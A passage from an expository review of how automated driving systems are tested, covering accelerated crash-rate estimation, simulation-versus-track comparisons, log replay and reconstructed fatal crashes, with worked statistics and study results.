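n = ((1 − P) / P) × (z² / b²)

Here P is the crash rate per test, b is the relative half-width and z depends on the confidence level. The 2023 study used 90% confidence, for which z is 1.645. Therefore

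n = (1 / 0.000000158) × (1.645² / 0.3²) ≈ 6.33 million × 30.1 ≈ 190 million

In practice, the tester has to wait for about 30 crashes. The accelerated tests reached the same precision about 2,100 times faster. At 400 metres per test, this cuts the driving from 47 million miles to about 23,000, all of it simulated. RAND's mileage calculation applies the same kind of statistics to miles on real roads.

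The 91,000 tests don't include the simulations used to train the network. However, the same trained traffic also worked for testing a different driving model without retraining, and was about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic. Testing was about 940 times faster for 25 km trips on a three-lane motorway and about 2,400 times faster at a busy German roundabout.

The comparison with ordinary traffic is good evidence that the weights were correct, but it can't rule out a small omission. With only about 37 crashes, the estimate from ordinary traffic has a margin of error of about 27% at 90% confidence. If the accelerated traffic missed a kind of crash responsible for a tenth of the risk, this comparison probably wouldn't reveal it.

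The 33 fixed actions are also a simplification, since real drivers can brake or steer by any amount. Ye and colleagues kept the actions continuous and used a normalizing flow, a neural network that generates samples and can also calculate the probability of each one. Importance sampling needs that probability to calculate the weights, and many other generative models can't readily provide it. They trained their model to favour short times to collision so that they wouldn't have to collect many crashes first. In car-following scenarios, their method needed 86.1% fewer tests than ordinary sampling.

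### A real car in virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS. It drove on a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The Lincoln was the only physical moving vehicle in the test. A traffic simulator received its position by radio, moved the virtual cars in response and sent their positions back, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

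The crash rate estimates reached the chosen precision after about 156 tests on the loop and 117 at Mcity. Ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, more than 100,000 times as many. The researchers used simpler traffic on the tracks than in the motorway simulations because they expected the full traffic model to require around 10,000 loops, too many for a university team. The 156 tests therefore measure the car's crash rate in that simplified traffic.

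The Lincoln's ADS received the positions of surrounding vehicles directly from the simulator by radio, according to the methods section. The virtual cars therefore bypassed the Lincoln's sensors, although the researchers did draw them into the front camera's images. The experiment tested planning and control on a real car, with real brakes, tyres and computing delays. It didn't test whether cameras, radar or lidar would detect another vehicle, or whether the tracker would continue to follow it, so a car that couldn't detect a white lorry against a bright sky could have performed just as well.

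Feng and colleagues concentrated on moving vehicles and road layout and suggested adding weather and other conditions later. The tests therefore couldn't include a flooded lane, but they could reveal unknown triggers that combine cut-ins, braking and lane changes.

### Unbiased with respect to what?

In the 2023 study, "unbiased" means that accelerated tests give the same crash rate on average as ordinary tests in the same simulator. Feng and colleagues also argue that the ordinary simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because they built it from recordings of real driving in Michigan, but importance sampling can't check this second claim.

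Any error in p carries over into the estimated crash rate. If tight cut-ins really happen three times in 10,000 but the model generates them only once in 10,000, engineers will underestimate the rate of those crashes by a factor of three. As with any simulator bias, running more tests won't correct this. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their crash probability is meaningful only if the underlying traffic distribution can be estimated.

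Dangerous scenarios have the least data. To estimate the frequency of a type of cut-in that occurs once in 10,000 cut-ins to within 20% at 95% confidence, engineers need about 96 examples, or about 960,000 recorded cut-ins, far more than many datasets contain. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) tries to fill this gap by modeling drivers as making reasonable but imperfect decisions. The model can generate rare events that the recordings lack, but their estimated frequency then depends partly on its theory of how people decide.

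Recordings of human drivers don't show how other people react to an automated driving system. Liu and Feng warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a vehicle seem either safer or more dangerous than it is.

### A driving test followed by a crash rate

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) proposed a two-part assessment: a Driver Licensing Test for known scenarios and a Driving Intelligence Test that estimates the crash rate in continuous traffic. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity. The operational design domain was US city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime with sunny or cloudy weather.

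The licensing test had 14 scenarios, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The researchers graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers brake. They left out trivial cases and those where a crash was unavoidable. Each remaining case ran three times, and a collision in any run failed the whole scenario.

Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios (the paper's introduction says eight, but its detailed results show six). It avoided a crash in all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but crashed in 26 of the 33 where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. One of those pedestrians was 14.7 metres away at the start, which the researchers classed as low risk. The car braked too late and at no more than 2.5 m/s². It also crashed in all 51 cases where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane.

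The crash-rate estimate comes from about 3,500 laps that the software drove in a simulation of Mcity. The traffic simulator multiplied the chance of a dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, capped at 10% for crashes at junctions and 1% for other crashes, and then weighted the results to correct for this. The estimate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. The human benchmark, from Michigan crash records, was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, or about one every 330,000 miles.

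Importance sampling is barely necessary for a car that crashes this often, because by the formula above, 30 crashes would take only about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving. The acceleration would matter much more for a commercial ADS with a crash rate near or below that of human drivers.

The main improvement over the 2023 track tests is that the traffic model now includes driver error. Every simulated driver has a small chance of temporarily failing to notice another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, almost the same as the real Michigan rate. It also reproduced the mix of crash types and locations in Ann Arbor. But Liu and colleagues had set the error probabilities using the same Michigan data, so the close match shows that the fitting worked. A stronger check would be to predict crashes in a city whose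 records were not used in the fitting.

The two Mcity results show that a simulated crash rate means little without its traffic model. The 2023 study would have needed 21 million ordinary tests, which by the sample-size formula implies about one crash in 700,000 tests. In the 2025 study, a newer version of Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. The studies used different planning software and different traffic, and one rate is per test while the other is per mile. Even so, the gap is far too large to quote either figure as "Autoware's crash rate".

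The Driving Intelligence Test also found failures that nobody had written a scenario for. At a small roundabout, another vehicle edged into the car's path, and the car planned a new route and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The researchers reported it to the Autoware developers, who fixed it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive through. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

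Failures like the one at the roundabout may not show up in the crash rate. Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the simulation or the ADS behaved abnormally, such as those in which a car got stuck. A stranded robotaxi may not hit anything, but it can disrupt the traffic behind it.

The 2025 crash-rate test still bypassed perception by giving the ADS the exact positions of other road users. Liu and colleagues suggest adding realistic simulated sensor data in future, which will be essential for systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. They also ran a small version of the licensing test on a physical track, where a Tesla Model 3 used its own sensors to detect a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The car passed all ten cases, which by the failure-free formula rules out only failure rates above about 26% in cases like these.

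## Whether failures found in simulation occur in a real car

Engineers can measure the sim-to-real gap by running the same scenarios in a simulator and with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this with a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum, a test track in California.

They simulated 1,294 test cases and chose seven to repeat on the track. Some of the seven had been failures in simulation and others passes. The team made 23 track runs:

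| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Pass | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

The simulator clearly helped in deciding what to test on the track. If its results had been unrelated to the track results, the chance of finding five or more of the six unsafe runs among those eight would have been less than 1%. But eight runs are too few to measure the share of simulated failures that also occur in a real car. The 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is 24% to 91%, and it should be even wider because several runs repeated the same case. The researchers also picked the seven cases deliberately, so the percentages don't apply to the other 1,287.

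The three false alarms waste some engineering time, but the single unsafe run after a simulated pass is more worrying because a missed failure may stay in the software until it occurs on the road.

### When the simulated car passes and the real one fails

Small-scale cars make it affordable to run far more comparisons. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre indoor track and a digital twin (a virtual copy of the car and track). Three neural networks, tested one at a time, steered from camera images at up to 3.1 mph, with no other traffic. In normal conditions, each network drove 50 laps on the real track and 50 on the virtual one without leaving the road.

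The researchers then altered the camera images while the car was driving, adding blur, noise or fog, or changing the brightness. DeepTest had made similar edits, but this test ran in closed loop. They tested three networks on 19 kinds of edit at five strengths each, for a total of 285 conditions, with one simulated lap and one physical lap per condition.

The real car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 conditions that the simulated car passed. The published results imply that about nine in ten simulated failures recurred on the real track. Fremont and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with passes more likely to carry over than failures. The difference may be partly due to the harsh image edits. The real car failed in 72% of all conditions, so a prediction of failure would often have been right by chance. The share of simulated failures that recur therefore depends on how hard the tests are, and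 a developer can't apply the figure from one study to another.

The difference between the simulated and real cars also depended on the kind of edit. With changes to brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps and the real one only 7. Patterns designed to mislead the networks instead caused more failures in simulation. One network failed 8 of 12 such tests in simulation and none with the real car, possibly because natural variation in real images weakened the pattern.

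Stocco and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one on simulated images and one on real images. Some of the differences may therefore come from the training rather than the test environment.

In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and in the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the real car followed a less smooth path. A team that compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

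The researchers also tried to predict which simulated passes were worth repeating with the real car. They ran a network several times on the same image, with some of its units randomly switched off each time, and measured how much its steering output varied. Repeating only the passes with above-median variation would have taken 42 real runs instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures. Choosing 42 at random would have caught about 12.

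### Sensors, brakes, delays and other drivers

The cut-in example shows how a small error in the simulator can reverse a verdict. The simulated ADS needs a gap of 13.3 m, so it passes a test at 14 m. Each row below changes one thing in the real world (the numbers are invented):

| What differs from the simulation | Gap needed | Real result at 14 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.3 m | Pass |
| Sensor data: the real camera takes 0.3 seconds longer to detect the other car | 16.3 m | Crash |
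| Vehicle dynamics: the real brakes manage only 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 15.0 m | Crash |
| Timing: the car's computer adds a delay of 0.1 seconds | 14.3 m | Crash |
| Other road users: the driver enters at 18 m/s instead of 20 | 18.0 m | Crash |

At a gap of 25 m, the car would pass the test in every row. Errors of this size change the result only near the boundary between passing and failing, where many of the most useful tests are. A larger error can change the result anywhere. For example, if the real camera never detected the other car, the ADS would crash even at 25 m.

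Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated some of these causes by replacing parts of the simulation with real ones. They used a small-scale car that had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles. One driving program was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned from real ones. The other had separate modules and found obstacles by lidar. The researchers tested both in a simulator, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, with the real car receiving real sensor data that had virtual obstacles added, and with everything real. The table gives the number of failed runs:

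| Program and layout | Simulator only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles in real sensor data | Everything real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
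| Lidar, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced failures that did not occur in reality and missed one that did. On the hard layout, the camera program always failed in simulation and never in reality. It still always failed when it drove the real car using simulated images, but the failures disappeared once the images were mostly real. The cause was therefore the rendering, not the simulated car's movement. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator did not reproduce a failure that happened every time in reality.

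As a further control for the lidar program, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, so the four real failures had come from perception.

Some of these comparisons are more convincing than others. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split of five out of five against none out of five would occur less than 1% of the time, and a split of four out of eight against none out of eight would occur about 8% of the time. The close match in the fourth column is less surprising because the room and the road in those images were real and only the obstacles were virtual. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, so a more realistic one might have a smaller gap.

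The researchers compared the dynamics of the simulated and real cars by sending both identical commands. The simulated car travelled 30% further on the same throttle commands. Its turning radius was 0.81 m too small on left turns, where the real radius was 1.79 m, but was off by only 0.16 m on right turns. They suspect that the digital twin had been tuned on right turns. These errors apparently had little effect on the hard layout, where the lidar program avoided every obstacle both in simulation and in reality once it had the true positions, but they might matter a great deal in an emergency swerve.

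A full-size car gives a better test of simulated dynamics. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) compared Volvo Cars' own simulator with a real Volvo at AstaZero, a test facility. The same version of the ADS drove in both, through three scenarios. It approached a stationary car at 70 km/h, met a cut-in at 30 km/h, and followed a car round a bend at 55 km/h until that car changed lanes and revealed a stationary one. They ran each scenario five times on the track and used all the runs except one of the third scenario.

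Fei and colleagues compared the recorded curves of speed, distance and acceleration instead of pass and fail verdicts. Most of the correlations were above 0.9. Correlation shows only whether two curves rise and fall together, though. A simulated car that always braked exactly half as hard as the real one would have a perfect correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also calculated a relative error:

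relative error = √(mean of (track value − simulated value)²) / √(mean of (track value)²)

In the half-braking example it would be 50%. The table gives the errors against the average of the track runs:

| Scenario | Speed | Distance to the target | Forward acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 4.6% | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Cut-in | 2.1% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane | 6.1% | 14.1% | 28.4% |

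The speeds match well, but they are easy to match when both cars start at the same speed and slow down for the same obstacle. A 14% distance error on a typical 30 m gap is about 4 m, enough to turn a near-miss into a crash.

Volvo's simulator also had ideal sensors, which detected every object within range and in view. Where detection range mattered, the engineers set the virtual sensor's range to match the real car's performance on the track. So the results are evidence about planning, control and vehicle dynamics, but not about perception, which caused the worst disagreements in the small-scale study.

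These studies provide less evidence about timing. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the real car's path may have been rougher partly because of the delay between the network's output and the car's mechanical response, which their simulator lacked, but they didn't test this separately. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving software on the same workstation in every kind of test to keep delays similar. This made the other comparisons fairer, but their results can't show what happens when a car's own computer is slower.

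None of the studies tested how other people drive. The small-scale cars encountered stationary obstacles or none, Volvo's moving target followed a programmed path, and Fremont and colleagues used a dummy that someone triggered by hand. A simulator could match the results of all these tests and still mispredict whether a human driver brakes, swerves or gives way when a robotaxi hesitates.

### Finding the same scenario in recorded data

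Developers can check some simulated failures without new driving. If an ADS fails to detect a pedestrian at a simulated junction, for example, they can search existing recordings for similar scenes and run the perception software on the real images. If the software misses those pedestrians too, the fault isn't just a product of the simulator's graphics.

Searching by hand is slow, so *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) automates the search. An engineer describes the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, as a set of ranges and conditions, such as "a car 4 to 10 metres ahead, and not in an intersection". The algorithm uses a map of the roads and labels that give each object's position, heading and type, rather than the images themselves.

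For each image, the algorithm determines whether the program could have generated a scene with those labels. It checks that the camera car is on a road and faces the right way, then that another car is 4 to 10 metres ahead, and finally that this car is outside the intersection. It rejects a possible match at the first check that fails. To find which labelled object plays which part in the scenario, it tries the possible assignments. Three parts and ten objects give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 assignments, so crowded scenes can take a long time.

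The researchers compared the algorithm with three people who searched the same 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They counted an image as a human match only if all three people chose it:

| Scenario | Human matches | Algorithm's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against the traffic | 0 | 2 |
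| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Cut-in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. It also found 20 others, of which 12 were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because a pedestrian labelled as being in the intersection was on a nearby pavement.

This experiment tested only the search. Kim and colleagues didn't run a perception system on the matches, so the paper doesn't show how many simulated failures recur on real images. The number of matches would also limit the conclusion. If the perception software handled all 50 correct pedestrian images, the failure-free formula would give 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 6% of such scenes, provided the images are a fair sample of them. With the two wrong-way images, the limit would be 78%, and with no images of a cut-in,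 there is no evidence about that scenario. The most dangerous scenarios will usually have the fewest matches. A developer can at least use an empty result to decide what to record next.

A matching image can also lack the condition that triggered the failure. The nuScenes labels used in the experiment did not cover glare or wet roads. If low sun had caused the simulated failure, the search would also return images of pedestrians at noon, and repeated successes on those images would wrongly suggest that the simulator had caused the failure.

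Matching single images is enough for many perception tests, but a cut-in happens over several seconds. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sequences. The labels include each vehicle's manoeuvre at each moment, such as following its lane or changing lanes. A recording matches if the program could have produced the same manoeuvres in response to the same positions. For example, if the program has a car change lanes between 1 and 15 metres from a stationary vehicle, a recording of a car changing lanes at 8 metres can match. The matching algorithm was more accurate than commercial AI models that process images and language, and orders of magnitude faster.

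Tests on the recordings are still open-loop, so they can check whether the ADS detects or predicts the cut-in, but not whether it avoids a crash.

### Repeating the simulation and adding other simulators

Fremont and colleagues repeated one simulation five times with identical settings and got different trajectories. They don't report any change in the pass/fail verdict, but a different trajectory can easily change it when the car passes or fails by a few centimetres.

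Large searches make this problem worse. If random variation caused a crash in 1% of runs that would normally be safe, 1,294 simulations would produce about 13 such crashes, mixed in with the repeatable ones. Rerunning each crash a few times would identify most of the random ones. Engineers shouldn't simply discard crashes that don't recur, though, because an ADS that crashes in 1% of identical situations may have a real timing fault.

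A simulator can also give more consistent results than a real car. In every layout that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested, the fully simulated runs either all passed or all failed. The real lidar-guided car failed half its runs on the hard layout, while all eight simulated runs passed.

Running the scenario in a different simulator might catch errors that rerunning it in the same one can't. Stocco and colleagues recommend using several digital twins with different strengths, and they cite work by Borg and colleagues that found low agreement between two simulators. When two simulators give different results, at least one must be mispredicting the real car's behavior, which is a good reason to run a track test.

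Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose one simulator produces 100 failures, of which 60 would happen in reality and 40 come from its own flaws (all the numbers here are invented). The engineers keep only those that a second simulator reproduces:

| How the second simulator behaves | Real failures kept | False failures kept | Share of kept failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has different flaws and repeats 20% of the false failures | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 86% |
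| It has similar flaws and repeats 80% of the false failures | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 60% |

If the two simulators have different flaws, the check removes most of the false alarms but also discards 12 real failures. If their flaws are similar, it still discards those 12 and doesn't improve the share of failures that are real. Two simulators that use the same graphics engine, or the same model of tyre grip, could easily have similar flaws.

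Requiring a failure to appear in both simulators is therefore reasonable when a team has a long list of failures and little time to investigate them. It's a poor rule for deciding that a scenario is safe, because a failure in either simulator should count until someone has explained it. A scenario can also pass in both simulators and still cause a real car to fail in a way that neither one models.

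### What a closed track can test

A closed track removes several of these doubts because the sensors and physics are real. It is especially useful for a known trigger that is hard to simulate, such as a flooded lane. A physical test can also reveal an influence that the simulator lacks, as the test in the unfamiliar room did for the camera program.

The other road users are much less realistic. At AstaZero, the other car was a soft target, a crushable dummy car on a low robotic platform. It let the team test a cut-in without risking a serious collision, but an ADS may detect a dummy earlier or later than it would detect a real car. The platform also followed its programmed path whatever the ADS did, whereas a real driver who realised there was too little room might have pulled back out of the lane. Tests that surround a real car with virtual traffic, like those at Mcity, can make the other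 vehicles react, but what the sensors detect is less realistic.

Track runs are also hard to repeat. A person had to drive the Volvo into position and start each scenario, so the cars began in slightly different places, and the soft target sometimes had trouble following its path. Even after Fei and colleagues aligned the recordings, the distance error in the last scenario was 8% and 11% for two of the track runs but 26% and 44% for the others. The simulation was the same each time, so the difference came from the track. A single track run therefore isn't enough to establish whether the simulator was right, because another run of the same test might give a different result.

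Set-up time also limits the number of runs. Each physical test took about five minutes even with the 1:16-scale car. Tests with a full-size car take longer, which helps explain why Fremont and colleagues repeated so few of their cases.

With so few tests, the choice of tests matters a lot. The developer usually knows them in advance and can adjust the ADS until it passes. A car tuned to stop for a dummy stepping out at one marked spot may do worse if the dummy starts two metres further back. An independent tester can reduce this problem by choosing the speeds, gaps and starting positions on the day. But the tester can still choose only scenarios that somebody has thought of, so a track is far better for reproducing a known trigger than for finding an unknown one.

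### From a few dozen runs to one in a million

Matched tests may not be enough to show that developers can trust a simulator's failure rate. For instance, if a car passes 30 scenarios in simulation and then passes all 30 on the track, that might not justify applying the simulator's rate of one failure in a million scenarios to the real car.

The claim fails because the real rate has two parts:

real failure rate = s × r + (1 − s) × m

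Let s be the share of scenarios that fail in simulation, r the share of those that also fail in reality, and m the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. If s is one in a million and r is 62.5%, the figure from Fremont and colleagues' eight runs, then failures found in simulation account for 0.625 real failures per million scenarios. If the simulator misses nothing, m is zero and this is the whole real failure rate. If it misses one failure in every 100,000 passes, the missed failures add 10 per million, and the real rate is 17 times as high.

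Nearly all scenarios pass in simulation, so even if only a tiny fraction m of them would fail in a real car, those missed failures can account for most of the risk. If 30 scenarios pass both in simulation and on the track, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that m is below about 10%. To show that m is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million track runs with no missed failures. At five minutes each, those runs would take more than 28 years of continuous testing.

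The true value of m is probably far below 10%, because most driving is uneventful and leaves plenty of room for small errors. Engineers usually test cases near the boundary between passing and failing, which is a sensible way to look for missed failures. But to convert the miss rate in these difficult cases into a real failure rate, they would also need to know how often such cases occur in real driving.

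Testers cannot assume that a simulator that matches a real car in one kind of scenario will match it in another. A simulator might reproduce a car's braking in 30 cut-ins almost perfectly and still treat a flooded lane as a dry one. The ADS would then pass every simulated flood test, and comparing more cut-ins would not reveal the mistake.

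## Recorded and generated traffic as a substitute for road exposure

Traffic provides plenty of evidence even when no ADS is driving. Instrumented cars record their surroundings, roadside cameras film whole junctions, and police keep files on serious crashes. Engineers can simulate these recorded situations to test an ADS on real events without endangering anyone. How well this works depends mostly on what the recordings leave out.

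### Log replay and its flaw

The simplest method is log replay. The ADS takes the place of the car that made the recording, and the simulator moves every other road user exactly as recorded. Unlike in open-loop replay, the ADS steers and brakes its own simulated car. The surrounding traffic stays realistic as long as the ADS drives as the human driver did.

Replayed traffic becomes unrealistic when the ADS drives differently from the human in the recording, because the other vehicles don't react. Suppose the human drove at a steady 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind, and the ADS slows gently at 2 m/s² (the numbers are invented). The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed. After t seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres, so the car behind hits the ADS after √20, or about 4.5 seconds. An attentive driver would have slowed down. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021)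 attributes such false collisions to "simulation drift". *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark for planning software, cites earlier work in which unresponsive traffic caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

Log replay can also hide faults. A recorded driver who made room for the original human driver will also make room for the ADS, even if the ADS never signals a merge. Bergamini and colleagues tested a planner that had wrongly learned to base its actions on the movement of other cars. The fault was hard to see in log replay but became clear once the other cars could react.

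*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly log replay performs when the automated car leaves its recorded path. The researchers gave the car a different but feasible path and replayed the other road users' recorded movements for eight seconds. At least one vehicle collided with the car in 83% of the 2,636 scenarios. The researchers deliberately chose paths that conflicted with the recorded traffic, so this percentage doesn't apply to ordinary driving, but close encounters are the ones testers most want to examine.

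Log replay remains in use partly because it gives every driving program the same traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among road users that react, but tests it with log replay so that errors in predicting the other road users don't affect the model's score.

### Simulated drivers and rebuilt scenes

The obvious fix is to replace the recorded drivers with software that responds to the ADS. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed rule that sets a car's speed according to the gap ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces this rule with simulated drivers learned from data. Bergamini and colleagues had earlier trained such drivers on 1,000 hours of recordings. When the researchers placed a stationary car in front of a moving one, 97% of the scenes ended without a collision.

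Learned drivers still react less well than their realism scores suggest. With log replay, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario that hit the automated car through their own fault. The best of six learned models reduced this to 0.14, although the researchers had selected conflicts that reasonable driving could avoid. That model averaged only 0.01 in the usual realism test, where it also controls the automated car. A model that controls both cars can coordinate them, but it can't coordinate with an independent ADS. A developer who picks simulated traffic by its realism score may therefore get simulated drivers that cause avoidable collisions with the ADS.

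Keeping simulated drivers close to the recording also limits how much they can react. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes an attempt to make them responsive while steering each one towards its recorded destination, but the drivers mostly repeated their recorded paths.

Recorded camera images, like recorded traffic, no longer fit once the ADS leaves the recorded path, because its cameras need views that nobody filmed. Neural reconstruction supplies these views by building a three-dimensional model of the street from the recording. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the model reproduces the recorded images, then renders it from new positions. This works well near the original path, but further away the images become blurred, with ghostly shapes or missing surfaces.

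Such defects can change a test result. *RECAST* (2026) tested one camera-based planner in reconstructed scenes, changing how the software drew the other vehicle but not its position. The outcomes differed, so a crash in a reconstructed scene may be caused by the rendering.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Crash files include events too rare to appear in most recorded driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used them in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* to simulate how Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) would behave in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area.

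The team started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded there from 2008 to 2017. Records were available for 92, but one of these was on a road that had since changed too much. The team then dropped roles that a Waymo car couldn't take, such as a motorcyclist or a pedestrian, along with unmapped routes and roads with speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes. In some of them the ADS could replace either driver, so there were 91 simulations.

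An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where they existed, the vehicles' data recorders. Its engineers didn't know that Waymo would use the reconstructions, or for what purpose.

Waymo then shifted the ADS's starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this shift, if the original driver had been speeding, an ADS that kept to the limit might reach the junction late and miss the collision by luck. The simulated other party took no evasive action, which usually made the test harsher than reality. The team ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

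Scanlon and colleagues use "initiator" for the road user who made the first unexpected move and "responder" for the one who had to react. These labels don't assign legal blame.

| Driver replaced by the ADS | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators mostly shows that the ADS obeys red lights, keeps to its lane and waits for a gap before turning. It never had to brake or swerve hard. Driving this way is an advantage over the people who caused those crashes, but the score doesn't show whether the ADS makes mistakes of its own.

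The responder results are a better test of how the ADS handles danger. In all three crashes that the ADS did not change, another vehicle hit it from behind. In the four crashes that it made less severe, someone turned left across its path, and the ADS reduced its impact speed by between 19% and 66%. It avoided all ten crashes in which a pedestrian made the first unexpected move.

The ADS didn't need to brake or swerve hard in 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder, which is surprising for crashes that killed someone. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the original drivers may have been distracted, or that the reconstructions may be inaccurate. The files also rarely recorded the surrounding traffic. If a bus had hidden a pedestrian from the original driver, the simulation might have omitted the bus, giving the ADS a clear view.

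Some of the other avoided crashes were close calls, and a small change in speed or position could have caused a collision. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, so the study didn't test what happens when the lidar performs worse than usual.

Waymo also chose the crashes, built the simulator, designed the alignment method and scored its own product. The blind reconstruction protects only one of these steps from bias, and outsiders can't repeat the others without Waymo's software. Waymo's public account, *Replaying real life* (2021), was more flattering than the paper. It reported that the ADS avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which it wasn't struck from behind. That figure includes four collisions that still happened, one of them with a 37% risk of serious injury.

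*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) later compared the ADS with a more demanding benchmark, a computer model of human responses called NIEON. Across 16 of the conflicts, the ADS reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. This is better evidence than outperforming drivers who had already crashed, but it still comes from Waymo's own simulation.

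Tests built from crash files cover only situations in which people failed, and a better simulator would not change that. A driver who stops at a flooded lane and turns round leaves no crash file, so an ADS that fails where people usually succeed could pass every test in the set. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an ADS may cause crashes in ways that human drivers don't, and say that Waymo looks for these by other methods.

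### Scenarios from reported ADS crashes

Records of ADS crashes avoid part of this problem because they include failures that human drivers might not have had. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, June 2026) describes a method that turns NHTSA's records of such crashes into simulated tests.

The method combines the standard fields in each crash record, such as road type and the vehicles' movements, with the written description. A language model rewrites the description to fit what the simulator can do, then converts it into numbers such as speeds and starting gaps. After a trial run, the model adjusts those numbers to bring the vehicles closer together.

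Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 crashes. They removed those with redacted descriptions, then kept only crashes in which both parties were going straight, turning left or turning right. That left 235, about a tenth of the total. They sorted these into 20 groups and generated one scenario for each. Seventeen scenarios matched their group's road type, movements and presence of roadworks, and the other three each had one detail wrong.

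The scenarios tested a simple car-following program in the MetaDrive simulator, not a commercial ADS. Four produced a collision at the first attempt, and all four contained roadworks. The program often hit traffic cones, which is a useful finding about its weaknesses. But the language model had added the roadworks to one of those four scenarios by mistake.

The language model also invented plausible crashes for one group of records that contained no useful description. It substituted alternatives for crashes that the simulator couldn't reproduce or that were another driver's fault. A scenario that started from a real failure may therefore retain little of what caused it. The filtering makes this worse because it removes cases such as reversing vehicles and movements recorded as "unknown".

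The method could help one developer test for failures that another developer's system has already had. It can't protect the public from the original crashes, because they happened with an ADS already on the road. Because it keeps only one scenario per group, it also discards how often each kind of crash occurred.

### Generated camera and lidar data

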